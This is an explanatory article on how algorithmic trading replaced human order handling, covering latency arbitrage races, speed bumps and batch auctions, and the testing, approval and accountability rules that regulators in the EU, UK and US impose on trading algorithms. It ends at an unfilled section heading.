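# Algorithmic trading: how markets are overseen when no person sees individual decisions

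## How trading decisions passed from people to machines

In algorithmic trading, a computer decides the timing, price, size or routing of orders with little or no human involvement. An order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity of something, often with a stated worst acceptable price. Fifty years ago, several people handled an order on its way to the market, and any of them could stop and question it. In today's large share and futures markets, computers send, change and cancel most orders, and usually no person examines an individual order before it takes effect. Firms and regulators instead oversee trading by approving algorithms before they run, limiting what they may send, halting them or the whole market when something goes wrong, and searching the records afterwards.

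The change took roughly a generation. Thirty years ago, most trading took place face to face or by telephone, according to the University of Edinburgh's *A Material Sociology of High-Frequency Trading*. Donald MacKenzie, the sociologist who led that project, reconstructed the change in *Trading at the Speed of Light* (2021), drawing on more than 300 interviews with traders, exchange staff, regulators and others.

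### One purchase of 10,000 shares

Suppose that in 1970 a pension fund manager decides to buy 10,000 shares of a company on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), at around $50 each. She telephones a broker. The broker's office passes the order to a clerk at the edge of the trading floor, and a floor broker carries it to the spot where that company's shares trade. (In Chicago's futures pits, runners did the carrying. Leo Melamed, later chairman of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, began as one in 1953, according to a Cato Institute review of MacKenzie's book.)

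The specialist, the one exchange member who runs the auction in that company's shares, waits there. He keeps the order book, a list of unfilled buy and sell orders ranked by price and usually by time of arrival. He also acts as a market maker, a trader who continuously offers both to buy and to sell and earns the difference between the two prices, called the spread.

The floor broker now has to use his judgement. If he asks for all 10,000 shares at once, everyone in earshot will raise their price. He might buy 2,000, wait, and see who else turns up. His problem is liquidity, meaning how much he can trade quickly without moving the price much, and a modern electronic order book shows it in numbers. Say the best offer to buy stands at $50.00 and the sell orders look like this:

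| Price | Shares for sale |
|---|---|
| $50.02 | 1,000 |
| $50.03 | 2,000 |
| $50.05 | 3,000 |
| $50.08 | 5,000 |

Buying 10,000 shares immediately means taking every share offered at the three lowest prices and another 4,000 at $50.08. The shares cost $500,550 in total, $350 more than they would have at the lowest price of $50.02. The purchase also raises the lowest offer by six cents, and everyone watching the order book can see the change.

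Today the fund's trader would more likely enter the whole quantity into an execution algorithm as a parent order, with instructions such as "finish by the close" and "pay no more than $50.20". The algorithm splits it into child orders. If it spread a hundred child orders of 100 shares evenly over the NYSE's six-and-a-half-hour trading day, it would send one about every four minutes. Real algorithms vary the size and timing so that other traders cannot spot the pattern. Some child orders wait in the book at $50.00 for a seller, others take the cheapest offer, and the algorithm picks the exchange for each. The manager still decides to buy, but the computer now makes all the decisions the floor broker used to make.

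*Equity market data for quarter ending June 2026* (2026), from the Australian markets regulator ASIC, puts the average trade on the main exchange's continuous order book at about A$2,000, so a purchase worth A$500,000 would take about 250 trades of that size. The book handled about 2.2 million trades a day, with eight orders for every trade. That implies around 17 million orders a day on one exchange in a mid-sized market, and no firm or regulator could hire enough people to read them.

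### The decisions that disappeared, and why

Better oversight was one of the original reasons for bringing in computers. Alongside the exchanges, a second US share market ran by telephone between dealers. MacKenzie and Pardo-Guerra (2014), in *Insurgent capitalism*, describe a flow of paper slips between desks that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US regulator of share markets, found hard to police. In 1963 an SEC study proposed a central computer to record dealers' prices, and perhaps to match buyers with sellers. The dealers' association adopted only the price recording. Its Nasdaq system, launched in 1971, showed dealers' prices on screens, which saved customers from ringing round to compare them, but dealing was still done by telephone.

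In 1976, the NYSE began routing orders electronically to the specialist. Nobody on the floor had to judge when and how to present these orders any more. For small orders, that judgement was worth less than the cost of carrying them across the room. The specialist still decided how to fill the orders.

Electronic routing also made it practical to send many orders at once. In programme trading, a computer sends orders for a whole basket of shares, typically fifteen or more, when preset conditions hold. A person still chose the strategy but no longer decided on each share separately, because no team of floor brokers could have bought the whole basket at once. In portfolio insurance, a related technique, managers sold share-index futures as the market fell, at a pace set by a rule rather than by their own judgement. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index lost 22.6% in one day. How much the mechanical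 selling deepened that fall is still in dispute.

People failed in the crash too. Nasdaq dealers had introduced a system in 1984 that filled small customer orders electronically at the dealer's quoted price, but as prices plunged, some dealers stopped processing those orders. The SEC pressed Nasdaq to make the quotes binding, and from June 1988 dealers had to honour them for orders up to a set size, which was 1,000 shares in heavily traded companies. The regulator deliberately took away the dealers' choice over whether to fill these orders, because some had used it to stop trading when customers most needed them. The rule also had an unplanned side effect. By the mid-1990s more than 2,000 people, whom the dealers called bandits, worked full time at profiting from dealers who were slow to update their quotes.

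Josh Levine and Jeffrey Citron, who wrote software for these "bandits", noticed that their users often wanted to trade with each other at prices the dealers would not offer. The dealers had been avoiding prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the spread at 25 cents or more, and they later paid a reported $910 million to settle claims over the practice. In February 1996 Levine and Citron launched Island, an electronic venue with a visible order book. A program called the matching engine executed a trade whenever a buy order and a sell order met, so no intermediary decided whether a customer could trade or at what price.

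Island also encouraged automated trading, which earlier venues had not. Nasdaq had at first banned direct connections from users' computers, and traders elsewhere resorted to robots that pressed keys. MacKenzie's book shows one, the "Clackatron", which the bank Lehman Brothers used around 2002 to type on a currency-trading keypad. Island sent out every displayed order and cancellation as a data feed and accepted orders in a standard electronic format, so a program could follow the market and place orders without a person at a screen.

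Margins then shrank as US share prices, which had moved in eighths of a dollar and later in sixteenths, switched to cents by April 2001. The smallest possible spread on 10,000 shares fell from $1,250 with eighths to $100. A person watching a few companies could hardly live on that, but a firm could still profit by using a computer to quote prices for hundreds at once. Orders also scattered over many more price levels, with fewer shares at each, so large purchases had to be split into more pieces. Trading desks increasingly left this to algorithms.

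Regulation NMS, which the SEC adopted in 2005, required trading venues to prevent trades at prices worse than the best displayed elsewhere, but it protected only quotes that a computer could accept immediately. Older rules had also protected manual quotes, so an electronic venue could have to wait for a person on the NYSE floor. The SEC reported in its *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (Federal Register, 2010) that nearly all commenters thought this arrangement seriously outdated. Under the new rule, routing programs compared venues to choose where to send each order, and specialists who took time to decide lost orders to faster markets.

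The same release compares trading in NYSE-listed shares in 2005 and 2009:

| | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| NYSE's share of the volume | 79.1% | 25.1% |
| NYSE's time to fill a small order | 10.1 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Trades per day, all venues | 2.9 million | 22.1 million |
| Average trade, all venues | 724 shares | 268 shares |

The SEC offered these Federal Register figures only as illustration. They do not isolate the effect of the rule, because the NYSE was automating its floor over the same years.

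By then trading firms had also moved their computers next to the exchanges' computers. Around 2002 Island began renting out space beside its matching engine, after a Kansas City firm called Tradebot found that its distance from New York put it at a disadvantage. Location mattered for deciding when to withdraw a quote. A market maker's main risk is being "run over", or left holding shares when the price turns. A server beside the matching engine can often cancel a stale quote before anyone takes it, faster than any person could react. MacKenzie and Pardo-Guerra found that by about 2008 a share-trading venue in North America, Western Europe or East Asia could hardly operate without such arrangements.

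In their account, the shift had commercial and regulatory causes as well as technical ones. Levine called his system "more evolved than designed". It spread partly because Nasdaq eventually bought it, including its code and programmers, and partly because regulators wanted venues to compete. Automated market makers also took their business to whichever venue suited their machines. No one had to decide whether people should stop reviewing individual trades.

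### Three kinds of algorithm

How much a person still decides depends on what the algorithm is for.

An execution algorithm carries out a person's decision to trade. The person chooses what to buy or sell, how much, the deadline, the worst acceptable price and usually the algorithm. The computer splits this parent order into smaller child orders and sets the timing, size and destination of each. The person can cancel the rest of the parent order at any point, and can judge the result by comparing the average price with the price at the start.

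With a market-making algorithm, no person decides on individual trades. The program keeps buy and sell orders in the order book, moves them as prices change, and trades whenever someone accepts one. People decide which markets to quote in, how much capital to risk, how large a position the program may build up and how it sets its spread. As a result, very few people are employed relative to the number of trading decisions. Virtu, a US firm, makes markets in more than 25,000 shares and other instruments in 36 countries and accounts for about a fifth of US share trading. MacKenzie's interviewees say it reached that position with at most 150 employees, or one for about every 170 instruments.

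Other algorithms choose the trades themselves, buying or selling based on where they predict a price is heading. Automated Trading Desk of Charleston, South Carolina, founded in 1988, was one of the earliest firms to trade this way. *A Material Political Economy* (MacKenzie, 2016) examines its price predictions. A typical clue to where share prices are heading is a move in share-index futures, which tends to come a fraction of a second before the same move in the shares. People pick the data, test the predictions, write the code and cap the losses, but they do not decide when to buy a given share and may learn of a purchase only from the day's records.

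Firms mix these functions. A market maker that cannot predict prices slightly ahead will soon lose money, so its program also contains a forecaster. High-frequency trading, the most familiar term in this field, doesn't fit into any single category. It has no precise legal definition, as the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014) notes. MacKenzie uses the term for automated trading on a firm's own account, at speeds no unaided human could match, where the profit depends on the speed. This includes much market making and prediction but excludes the algorithm executing a pension fund's 10,000-share order. In his account, people at these firms still sometimes adjust settings during the day, though less often than they used to.

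### How much trading is algorithmic

There is no agreed figure, and the ones in circulation count different things.

The clearest measurement of automated trading comes from futures markets, though it is now old. Haynes and Roberts (2019), in *Automated Trading in Futures Markets*, sorted transactions at the Chicago exchange group CME by whether an automated system or a person had originated the order. The automated share rose in every major product group compared with the previous two years, but people kept a larger share of the more complicated trades. In the main US share-index future, computers accounted for 77% of the volume in simple purchases and sales, but only 32% in spread trades, which combine two or more contracts in a single deal.

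For shares, the evidence is much weaker. *Beyond the Data*, an article in the trade magazine The TRADE, gives ranges for the US and Europe without defining what they measure. It loosely credits them to JP Morgan, Bloomberg and a survey by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), but that survey covers currencies and derivatives, not shares. Estimates of the high-frequency share are also rough, because most trading is anonymous. The French regulator, the AMF, studied trading from 2018 to 2025 and found that high-frequency traders predominated during continuous trading, while banks accounted for most of the turnover at the close. The closing phase makes up about a third of all trading in the largest French shares, so a figure for continuous trading alone would overstate the high-frequency share of the whole day's trading.

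The currency figure, from the BIS's *The FX trade execution landscape* (2025), measures electronic trading, which includes trades a person makes by clicking on a price, so the algorithmic share must be lower. Two-fifths of the volume is not electronic, which makes the common claim that algorithms do more than 90% of currency trading hard to believe.

The available figure for US government bonds, by contrast, probably understates algorithmic trading. The Federal Reserve's *Principal Trading Firm Activity in Treasury Cash Markets, Accessible Data* (2020) counts volume by type of firm. One category is principal trading firms, which trade on their own account and mostly by algorithm, but their share leaves out the algorithms that dealers run. Even this count became possible only in April 2019, when a new rule made the electronic platforms identify their customers in trade reports (Federal Reserve,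 2020, accompanying note). A newer figure from the consultancy Crisil Coalition Greenwich is again for electronic trading, and covers only deals between dealers and their clients.

| Market | Period | Share | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US shares | about 2022 | 60–73% | "Algorithmic", undefined | The TRADE |
| European shares | about 2022 | 40–50% | "Algorithmic", undefined | The TRADE |
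| Many leading markets | 2017–18 | about half | High-frequency trading | MacKenzie |
| CME currency futures | Nov 2016–Oct 2018 | 84.4% | Orders from automated systems | Haynes and Roberts |
| CME share-index futures | Nov 2016–Oct 2018 | 73.7% | Orders from automated systems | Haynes and Roberts |
| CME interest-rate futures | Nov 2016–Oct 2018 | 71.2% | Orders from automated systems | Haynes and Roberts |
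| CME agricultural futures | Nov 2016–Oct 2018 | 55.5% | Orders from automated systems | Haynes and Roberts |
| Currencies, worldwide | April 2025 | 59% | Electronic trading, people included | BIS |
| US government bonds | Apr–Dec 2019 | 21% | Principal trading firms | Federal Reserve |
| US government bonds, dealer to client | May 2026 | 59% | Electronic trading, people included | Crisil Coalition Greenwich |

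## How fast machines trade, and attempts to slow them down

A trading computer can react to a price change, send an order and learn the result before a person has noticed the change. *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) measured how quickly people respond to a simple visual signal. In New Zealand, 1,469 adults pressed a mouse button as soon as a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. They took 231 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) on average, or 213 once the researchers subtracted the delay in the equipment. They spent more than half of that time noticing the target rather than moving the finger.

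Judging an order takes much longer. A reviewer has to read the security, the side (buy or sell), the quantity and the price, then compare them with the current market and the firm's holdings. Even a practised reviewer would need several seconds.

Trading firms measure their delays in microseconds (millionths of a second). Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill's *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (2021) found that the fastest firms on the London Stock Exchange in 2015 could respond to an update from the exchange in 29 microseconds. More than 7,000 such responses would fit into the time a person takes to press a button. Information can take longer to travel between exchanges than to process. It takes 185 to 341 microseconds to travel between the exchanges' data centres in New Jersey, according to Judge Rosenbaum's opinion in *Citadel Securities LLC versus U.S. Securities and Exchange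 Commission* (2026), a case about one exchange's attempt to slow trading down.

### Races for the same trade

When share-index futures jump in Chicago, quotes for related shares and funds around the world are out of date. Fast traders try to buy at the old prices while market makers try to cancel their quotes. Traders call this sniping, or picking off stale quotes, and economists call it latency arbitrage. Everyone has seen the same public news, so the profit goes to whoever's message arrives first.

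These races are hard to see in ordinary market data, which record only the messages that changed the order book and so omit the attempts of traders who arrived too late. The exchange does notify those traders that their attempts failed, and Aquilina and colleagues based their study on these failures. The Financial Conduct Authority, the UK regulator where two of them worked, used its legal powers to obtain the London Stock Exchange's full message traffic for the 350 largest UK shares. The data cover 43 trading days in autumn 2015 and contain about 2.2 billion messages.

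The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade or cancel orders in the same share at the same price, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed. At least one had to be trying to trade. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been responding to the first. The researchers calculated this window for each race by adding the 29-microsecond minimum reaction time to the time the exchange took to process the first message (typically about 150 microseconds), and capped the total at 500 microseconds.

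The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest UK companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. The median margin was 46 microseconds and the mean 79. In about 4% of races, the loser's message had reached the exchange first, but small random delays inside the exchange's systems reversed the order. Added together, a share's races took up 43 milliseconds of the trading day, a fifth of the time a person needs to press a button. These races accounted for about 22% of the day's trading volume in FTSE 100 shares.

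The winner of a race made about £2 on average, and in a fifth of races the trade showed a loss one second later. Six firms won 82% of the races. The researchers estimate that sniping cost other investors about £53 for every £1 million they traded outside races, compared with an average spread of just over £300 on that amount. If market makers no longer had to cover these losses, the cost of trading would fall by 17%. Extrapolating these results to share markets worldwide gives a total of around $5 billion a year at stake.

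The worldwide figure is the least certain, because it extrapolates from nine weeks of data on one exchange to every share market in the world. It also depends on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. With windows from 50 microseconds to 3 milliseconds, the estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. That the races happen, and how fast they are, is much better established, because the exchange timestamped every message using a single clock.

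US futures markets show signs of similar races. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of CME data, treats races as the leading explanation for separate transactions that occur within a few microseconds of each other. But the exchange's public data leave out failed attempts, so the study cannot rule out that traders were reacting to the previous transaction, or that the exchange was releasing orders in bunches.

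### What it would take to review every order

Suppose a firm sends 10 million orders a day and requires a person to approve each one. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each order and takes no breaks can check 2,340 in a trading day of six and a half hours, so the firm would need about 4,270 reviewers.

A firm could in principle hire enough people to approve every order, but each order would still be ten seconds out of date when approved, because more staff would shorten the queue without making anyone read faster. A FTSE 100 share has a race about once a minute, so there would be on average one race for every six of those ten-second waits.

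Option prices would be even harder for a person to approve. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell a share at a set price by a set date, so one share can have many options with different prices and dates. US exchanges list about 1.5 million options, compared with some 11,000 shares and similar securities. According to Rosenbaum's opinion, one change in a share's price can force a market maker to update hundreds or even thousands of option prices. A single reviewer would need nearly three hours to approve a thousand of them.

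The firm could let its computer cancel orders freely and have people approve only new ones. That would protect it from sniping, but after every price change it would have no quotes in the market for at least ten seconds, and a market maker earns money only while it is quoting.

### Why a firm cannot slow down alone

A market maker that offers to buy 1,000 shares at $50.00 and to sell 1,000 at $50.02 earns $20 each time it does both. If the index future jumps and the share is suddenly worth $50.08, a faster trader can buy the 1,000 shares at $50.02. The market maker then loses $60, which is what it earns from three ordinary rounds. A fast market maker will sometimes cancel its offer in time, but never if it has to wait for a reviewer. A market maker that waits could cover its losses by quoting $49.97 and $50.05, but then customers would go to competitors with better prices.

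Budish had set out the theory in 2015 with two other economists, Peter Cramton and John Shim. They traced the problem to exchanges processing messages one at a time, in order of arrival. Even if every firm sees the news at the same instant and has identical equipment, one message has to be processed first. With five equally fast firms, one quoting and four trying to snipe, the quoting firm cancels its quote before being sniped only one time in five. If it is slower than the others, it is sniped every time.

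*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party's best choice leaves all of them worse off. Every firm has to buy speed to avoid being sniped, but once they all have it, none is ahead, and investors pay for it through wider spreads.

Slower firms do survive. In the London races, participants outside the six fastest firms had posted 58% of the orders that snipers filled, but did only about 20% of the sniping. An extension of the 2015 model offers an explanation by showing that a slow firm that spends nothing on speed can just break even at the spread fast firms charge. But if that firm had to wait ten seconds to react, far more than a handful of specialists could pick off its quotes, because even a person with a screen and a mouse would be fast enough.

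Options traders have described the same pressure. One market maker told the SEC that it spent at least $10 million a year on reducing these losses, without eliminating them. Another, Volant Trading, said the cost of keeping up had forced it out of the business. Both were commenting on a proposal to slow down their faster rivals, so they had reason to stress the burden, but their accounts fit the London evidence. If a firm would lose money by slowing down alone, the exchange or the regulator has to impose any delay on everyone.

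### IEX's 350 microseconds

The best-known delay of this kind is at IEX, a US exchange that sends all incoming orders through a 38-mile coil of fibre-optic cable, which slows them by 350 microseconds. The coil also slows market makers who want to change their quotes, so by itself it would not help them against snipers. The protection comes from IEX's own computer, which receives other exchanges' prices without this delay.

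Suppose a share's price changes on an exchange 200 microseconds away, and a sniper there reacts instantly. The sniper's order reaches IEX after 200 microseconds, enters the coil, and comes out at 550. IEX's computer receives the new price at about 200 microseconds, so it has the next 350 to act. If its software predicts that a protected quote is about to become stale, it cancels or reprices that quote before the order leaves the coil, and the sniper can't trade against it at the old price.

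In 2016, when IEX applied to become an exchange, the SEC had to decide whether a delayed quote could still count as immediately available, which Regulation NMS required of protected quotes. The SEC accepted delays too small to matter, and its staff put the limit at one millisecond, about a two-hundredth of the time a person takes to press a button.

When IEX started up as an exchange, it moved shares to the new system in alphabetical order, so researchers could measure the delay's effects by comparing shares that had moved with those still waiting. Hu (2018), in *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery*, found that trading costs fell on average, and fell further in shares that had already traded heavily on IEX. Adverse selection, the losses market makers suffer when they trade with someone who knows more or reacts sooner, also fell. The results on how well prices absorbed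 information were mixed. IEX gained exchange status at the same time as these shares got the delay, so the delay may not explain all of these changes.

IEX's own data suggest that sniping is concentrated in very brief moments. About 24% of its share trading took place while its software was signalling an imminent price change. Those signals were active for only 0.007% of the trading day, or less than two seconds. In 2022 a US appeals court accepted this as evidence that fast traders were targeting those moments.

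IEX then proposed the same approach for options. The SEC approved it in September 2025, and Citadel Securities, one of the largest high-frequency traders and market makers, challenged the approval in court. Citadel argued that the SEC had no proper data showing latency arbitrage in options and had not shown that the software would not affect ordinary investors' orders. The court rejected the challenge in May 2026. It had to decide whether the SEC had acted reasonably on the evidence, a much easier standard to meet than proof that the delay will lower costs. The new market opened on 2 October 2026, according to OCC (2026), the clearing house for US options, so there has been little time to measure its effects. After ten years, IEX's share exchange handles a little over 4% of US share trading.

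### Europe's abandoned half-second

The European Parliament wanted a much longer delay, which would have applied after an order was placed. During the negotiations over MiFID II, the EU's 2014 law on securities markets, it voted that every order must stay valid for at least 500 milliseconds. According to Finextra's *European Parliament votes in favour of tougher rules to curb HFT*, traders could not have cancelled or changed an order during that time.

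A minimum resting time would stop firms from posting quotes and cancelling them before anyone can use them. But it would make matters worse for the market maker in the earlier example. When the share price jumps to $50.08, the market maker would have to leave its offer at $50.02 in place until the half-second was up, and any fast trader could take it. Market makers would presumably have protected themselves with wider spreads or smaller quantities.

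Lawmakers dropped the provision from the final text after some in the industry objected. Euromoney reported concerns that it would reduce liquidity and push trading to other jurisdictions. The law instead made high-frequency firms obtain a licence, limited the ratio of unfilled orders to trades, and required firms to label algorithmic orders. Because the dropped provision never took effect, nobody could measure its impact.

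### Batch auctions and Taiwan's reversal

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed that exchanges switch to frequent batch auctions. In these auctions, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them at a single price. Orders that arrive within the same interval count as simultaneous.

In the earlier example, the market maker would have until the end of the interval to withdraw its offer at $50.02. If it failed to, four snipers might all bid for the 1,000 shares, and the highest bid would win. A bid of $50.03 would lose to one of $50.05, so competition would push the price towards $50.08. The market maker would receive roughly what the shares were now worth, leaving the snipers almost no profit.

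Speed would still help if the news came just before the auction closed. Suppose auctions run every tenth of a second and the fastest sniper can react 50 microseconds sooner than the market maker. That lead would matter only for news that arrives in one 50-microsecond window of each interval, about one time in 2,000, so paying millions for a slightly faster connection would no longer make much sense.

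The 17% saving applies to designs like this one, but Aquilina and colleagues calculated it using data from London's continuous market and did not observe an exchange making the switch. The opposite switch can be studied in Taiwan, where the stock exchange moved from auctions to continuous trading on 23 March 2020. It had run auctions about every five seconds since 2014 and was the only major market to do so throughout the trading day, the Taipei Times (2020) reported.

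*On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) found that adverse selection rose substantially after the change, as the theory predicts. Other trading costs fell, offsetting part of the increase. An earlier draft by Indriawan and colleagues was more negative, reporting higher trading costs overall and fewer shares displayed in the order book. They also found that trading volume rose, and thought latency arbitrage was the likely reason.

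Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) used Hong Kong as a comparison and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that spreads narrowed, liquidity increased and prices became steadier. It counted the extra volume as a benefit. The firm makes its money in continuous markets, so it had a clear interest in the answer. The switch to continuous trading also came in the middle of the pandemic sell-off, and if the turmoil affected Taipei and Hong Kong differently, the comparison would wrongly attribute the difference to continuous trading.

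Higher volume is poor evidence for either side, because over a fifth of London's volume came from races. Indriawan and colleagues' result on adverse selection deserves more weight, because it fits both the theory and the London data. It is less clear whether investors in Taiwan paid more overall. Taiwan's experience also might not apply to auctions held ten times a second, where investors hardly have to wait to trade.

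### Could a person review orders during the delay?

All these measures were aimed at the advantage of being fastest. Only the longest of them comes near the time a reviewer would need.

| Measure | Length | What has to wait | Compared with a 213-millisecond button press |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEX's coil | 350 microseconds | Every incoming order | About 1/600 |
| Batch auction, as in the example | Up to 100 milliseconds | The trade | Less than half |
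| European resting time (dropped) | 500 milliseconds | Cancelling or changing an order | Just over twice |
| Taiwan's auctions, 2014–2020 | About 5 seconds | The trade | About 23 times |

At IEX, another computer uses the delay to decide what happens to the quote, so slowing orders down adds an automated decision. The European rule would have prevented traders from cancelling an order for half a second, giving a person time to see the quote and perhaps click on it. The order could still have traded as soon as it arrived, so the rule would not have given anyone time to inspect it first.

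The five seconds between Taiwan's auctions were long enough for a trader to look at the last price and respond, but too short for people to review a large firm's orders. If a firm sent 10 million orders evenly over a six-and-a-half-hour day, each auction would include about 2,140 of them. At ten seconds per order, one person would need nearly six hours to review that batch, so the firm would again need about 4,270 people to keep up. They would also have to read twice as fast to finish any order before its auction closed.

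In practice, a firm would send fewer orders under this system, because it would have no reason to change a price several times between auctions. But if it made markets in 1,000 stocks, with one order to buy and one to sell in each, it would still have 2,000 orders to approve for each auction. Even with one reviewer per stock, the auctions would have to be at least 20 seconds apart. The firm would employ 1,000 people just to approve its quotes, several times Virtu's entire staff in MacKenzie's account. Trading halts that last for minutes give people more time to think, but exchanges impose them only after prices have moved a long way.

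## What people approve before an algorithm trades, and who answers for it

Even when nobody can check each order in time, a firm can check the program that sends the orders, and EU and UK law requires it to. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known in the industry as RTS 6, which took effect in January 2018. The UK kept these rules after leaving the EU. A firm must test each trading algorithm, and someone chosen by senior management must authorise its release. If the algorithm sends a million orders each trading day and nobody changes it for six months, that one authorisation covers about 125 million orders.

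These rules still apply when a trader authorises orders, singly or in batches, before the computer sends them, as happens at some firms. ESMA (2026), the EU's securities markets regulator, says in a non-binding briefing that trading is algorithmic if a computer has set the price, quantity or timing of an order, even if a person approves the order afterwards. A program that only points out an opportunity to a trader falls outside the rules, as long as no algorithm then carries out the trade.

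### One algorithm's route to the market

Suppose a London trading firm has written a program to make markets in 200 UK shares. The firm first enters it in an inventory of its algorithms. RTS 6 requires a firm to know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for every order, though it doesn't mention an inventory. A good entry, according to the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), covers what the algorithm is meant to do, who owns it, who may run it and in which markets. Some also list its risk limits. A compliance officer who can't read the code depends heavily on the entry.

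The developers then run a conformance test, which checks that the program works with the exchange's systems. They might send an order, change it, cancel it, and confirm that the program reads each of the exchange's replies correctly. The test also covers the exchange's price data. It checks only communication, so a program that passes can still make bad trades.

Firms use simulation to test whether the program trades sensibly, and the simulation must run on systems separate from the live ones. Testers might replay a day when prices fell 7% in a few minutes, then check how much the program bought on the way down and whether it stopped when it should have. RTS 6 requires the firm to ensure that the program does nothing unintended, keeps working in stressed markets and does not contribute to disorderly trading. It lets the firm choose the scenarios and sets no pass mark.

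The authorised person now decides whether to release the program, based on test results, a description of the strategy and a set of proposed limits. There are no orders to review yet. RTS 6 does not list the documents this person must read. At many of the firms the FCA reviewed, several departments also had to approve the release. Before release, the firm must also limit how many securities the algorithm can trade, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it can build up and the number of venues it can use. Automatic checks on each order can enforce some of these limits.

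The first live trades are small. Our market maker might start with five of its 200 stocks and quote only 100 shares at a time. For a few days, staff again examine individual trades, but only after they happen, to judge the program. If they are satisfied, the firm adds more stocks and raises the limits. RTS 6 requires this kind of controlled release but leaves the pilot's length and the decision to end it to the firm's own procedures.

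After full release, someone designated by senior management has to review every material change before it goes live, and the firm has to record what changed, when, who changed it and who approved it. The firm also has to tell the traders in charge of the algorithm, the compliance department and the risk department about changes in how the systems work. RTS 6 does not define "material", but ESMA's briefing interprets it as any modification that may alter the algorithm's behaviour, its risks or its compliance with the rules. By that standard, moving the market maker to a new exchange could be material even if nobody changes its code.

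Once a year the firm assesses all its algorithms, along with its approval procedures and emergency plans. The risk department writes the report, the internal audit department checks it if there is one, and senior management approves it. The firm also has to show that its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. The test is therefore easier after a quiet spell. If the busiest day in the past six months brought 20 million messages, the firm has to cope with 40 million, even if a turbulent day the year before brought 50 million.

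### What the FCA found at ten firms

The FCA's August 2025 review of ten principal trading firms of different sizes gives an unusually detailed public account of how firms carry out these steps. The FCA read each firm's latest self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents to check whether the firm had addressed every part of RTS 6 and what evidence it offered. It then requested more data and met firms to discuss particular areas.

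The self-assessments were better than in the FCA's previous review, in 2018. Most firms had a complete inventory, a documented release procedure and a consistent definition of a material change. Firms released algorithms slowly and in phases, and many required full approval before using an algorithm in a new market, even if it had run for years elsewhere. Some tested algorithms by replaying the most stressful market periods they could find, and added new periods as they occurred. At some firms a senior manager had to approve every change, material or not, and some firms checked for changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor.

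RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work and enough authority to challenge the people who run them. At some firms they questioned developers closely about how an algorithm would behave in the market, but at others they knew too little about the technology to challenge much and had less of a role in the main decisions. A compliance officer in that position can check that the paperwork is complete, but not whether the developers have missed something.

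Firms that bought algorithms from outside relied on the vendor's simulations, and some did not understand well how the vendor had developed them. Under RTS 6, a firm may use a vendor's test system but remains fully responsible for the testing. ESMA says that firms are also fully responsible for the algorithms they buy.

Some firms mainly tested whether an algorithm worked, and considered market abuse more thoroughly in post-trade surveillance. An algorithm could pass such tests and still place manipulative orders on its first day. Some firms had out-of-date policies, had no clear definition of a material change, or did not tell the board about releases. Some self-assessments left out parts of RTS 6, such as compliance training.

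The FCA mostly referred to "some" or "many" firms and gave few counts, so it is hard to tell how common each weakness was. It also relied largely on the firms' own documents and explanations. The review is good evidence about procedures, but it contains no figures on how often an approved algorithm later went wrong.

According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a response to a freedom of information request, two firms had to give an attestation, a formal commitment to put something right. The FCA had made no further data requests since the review. This is little evidence of how closely it was following up, because the response came out in September, only weeks after the review was published.

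### Who answers for the algorithm

In the United States, responsibility starts with the broker whose identifier is on the order. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5 when brokers were letting customers trade electronically under the brokers' identifiers. Paragraph (e) of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2011), requires the broker to review its controls at least once a year. The chief executive must certify annually that the controls and supervisory procedures comply with the rule and that the review took place.

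The certificate covers only the controls around the algorithms, so a chief executive could sign it truthfully without knowing what any particular algorithm does.

A second certificate, required by FINRA's *3130. Annual Certification of Compliance and Supervisory Processes*, concerns a broker's supervision as a whole. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is the industry-funded body that oversees US brokers. Before signing, the chief executive must consult the chief compliance officer and, where appropriate, other staff and outside advisers. If two people share the role of chief executive, each is responsible for the entire certificate, so neither can leave responsibility for the technology to the other.

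FINRA has also extended some responsibility for trading rules from the trading desk to the people who design algorithms. Since January 2017, those primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying algorithms for trading shares have had to pass an exam on the rules and register as securities traders, as have those who supervise that work day to day. Programmers who only write code to someone else's design need not register. FINRA had earlier suggested, in 2015 guidance, that firms keep a plain summary of each algorithm's purpose so that supervisors don't have to start by reading the code.

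The UK's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to trading firms since December 2019, divides responsibility among senior managers in advance. Each one needs the FCA's approval and has a written statement of his or her responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the FCA can act against that manager personally, but it has to show that he or she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

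A manager accused of failing to take reasonable steps will point to the file of tests, reviews and signatures. Managers therefore have a stronger reason to insist on thorough procedures than to ask whether the procedures work. *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) makes a similar point about the European rules, which leave so much to firms that a firm could comply formally while doing little for market stability.

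Min and Borch, however, describe earlier research by Nathan Coombs on a 2013 German law that made firms label the algorithm behind each order. Coombs found that the law gave compliance officers more power and brought them closer to the firms' daily operations, although the regulators knew it was imperfect. He drew partly on interviews with those regulators, who may have taken a generous view of their own work.

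### What the staff do, and how well they understand their systems

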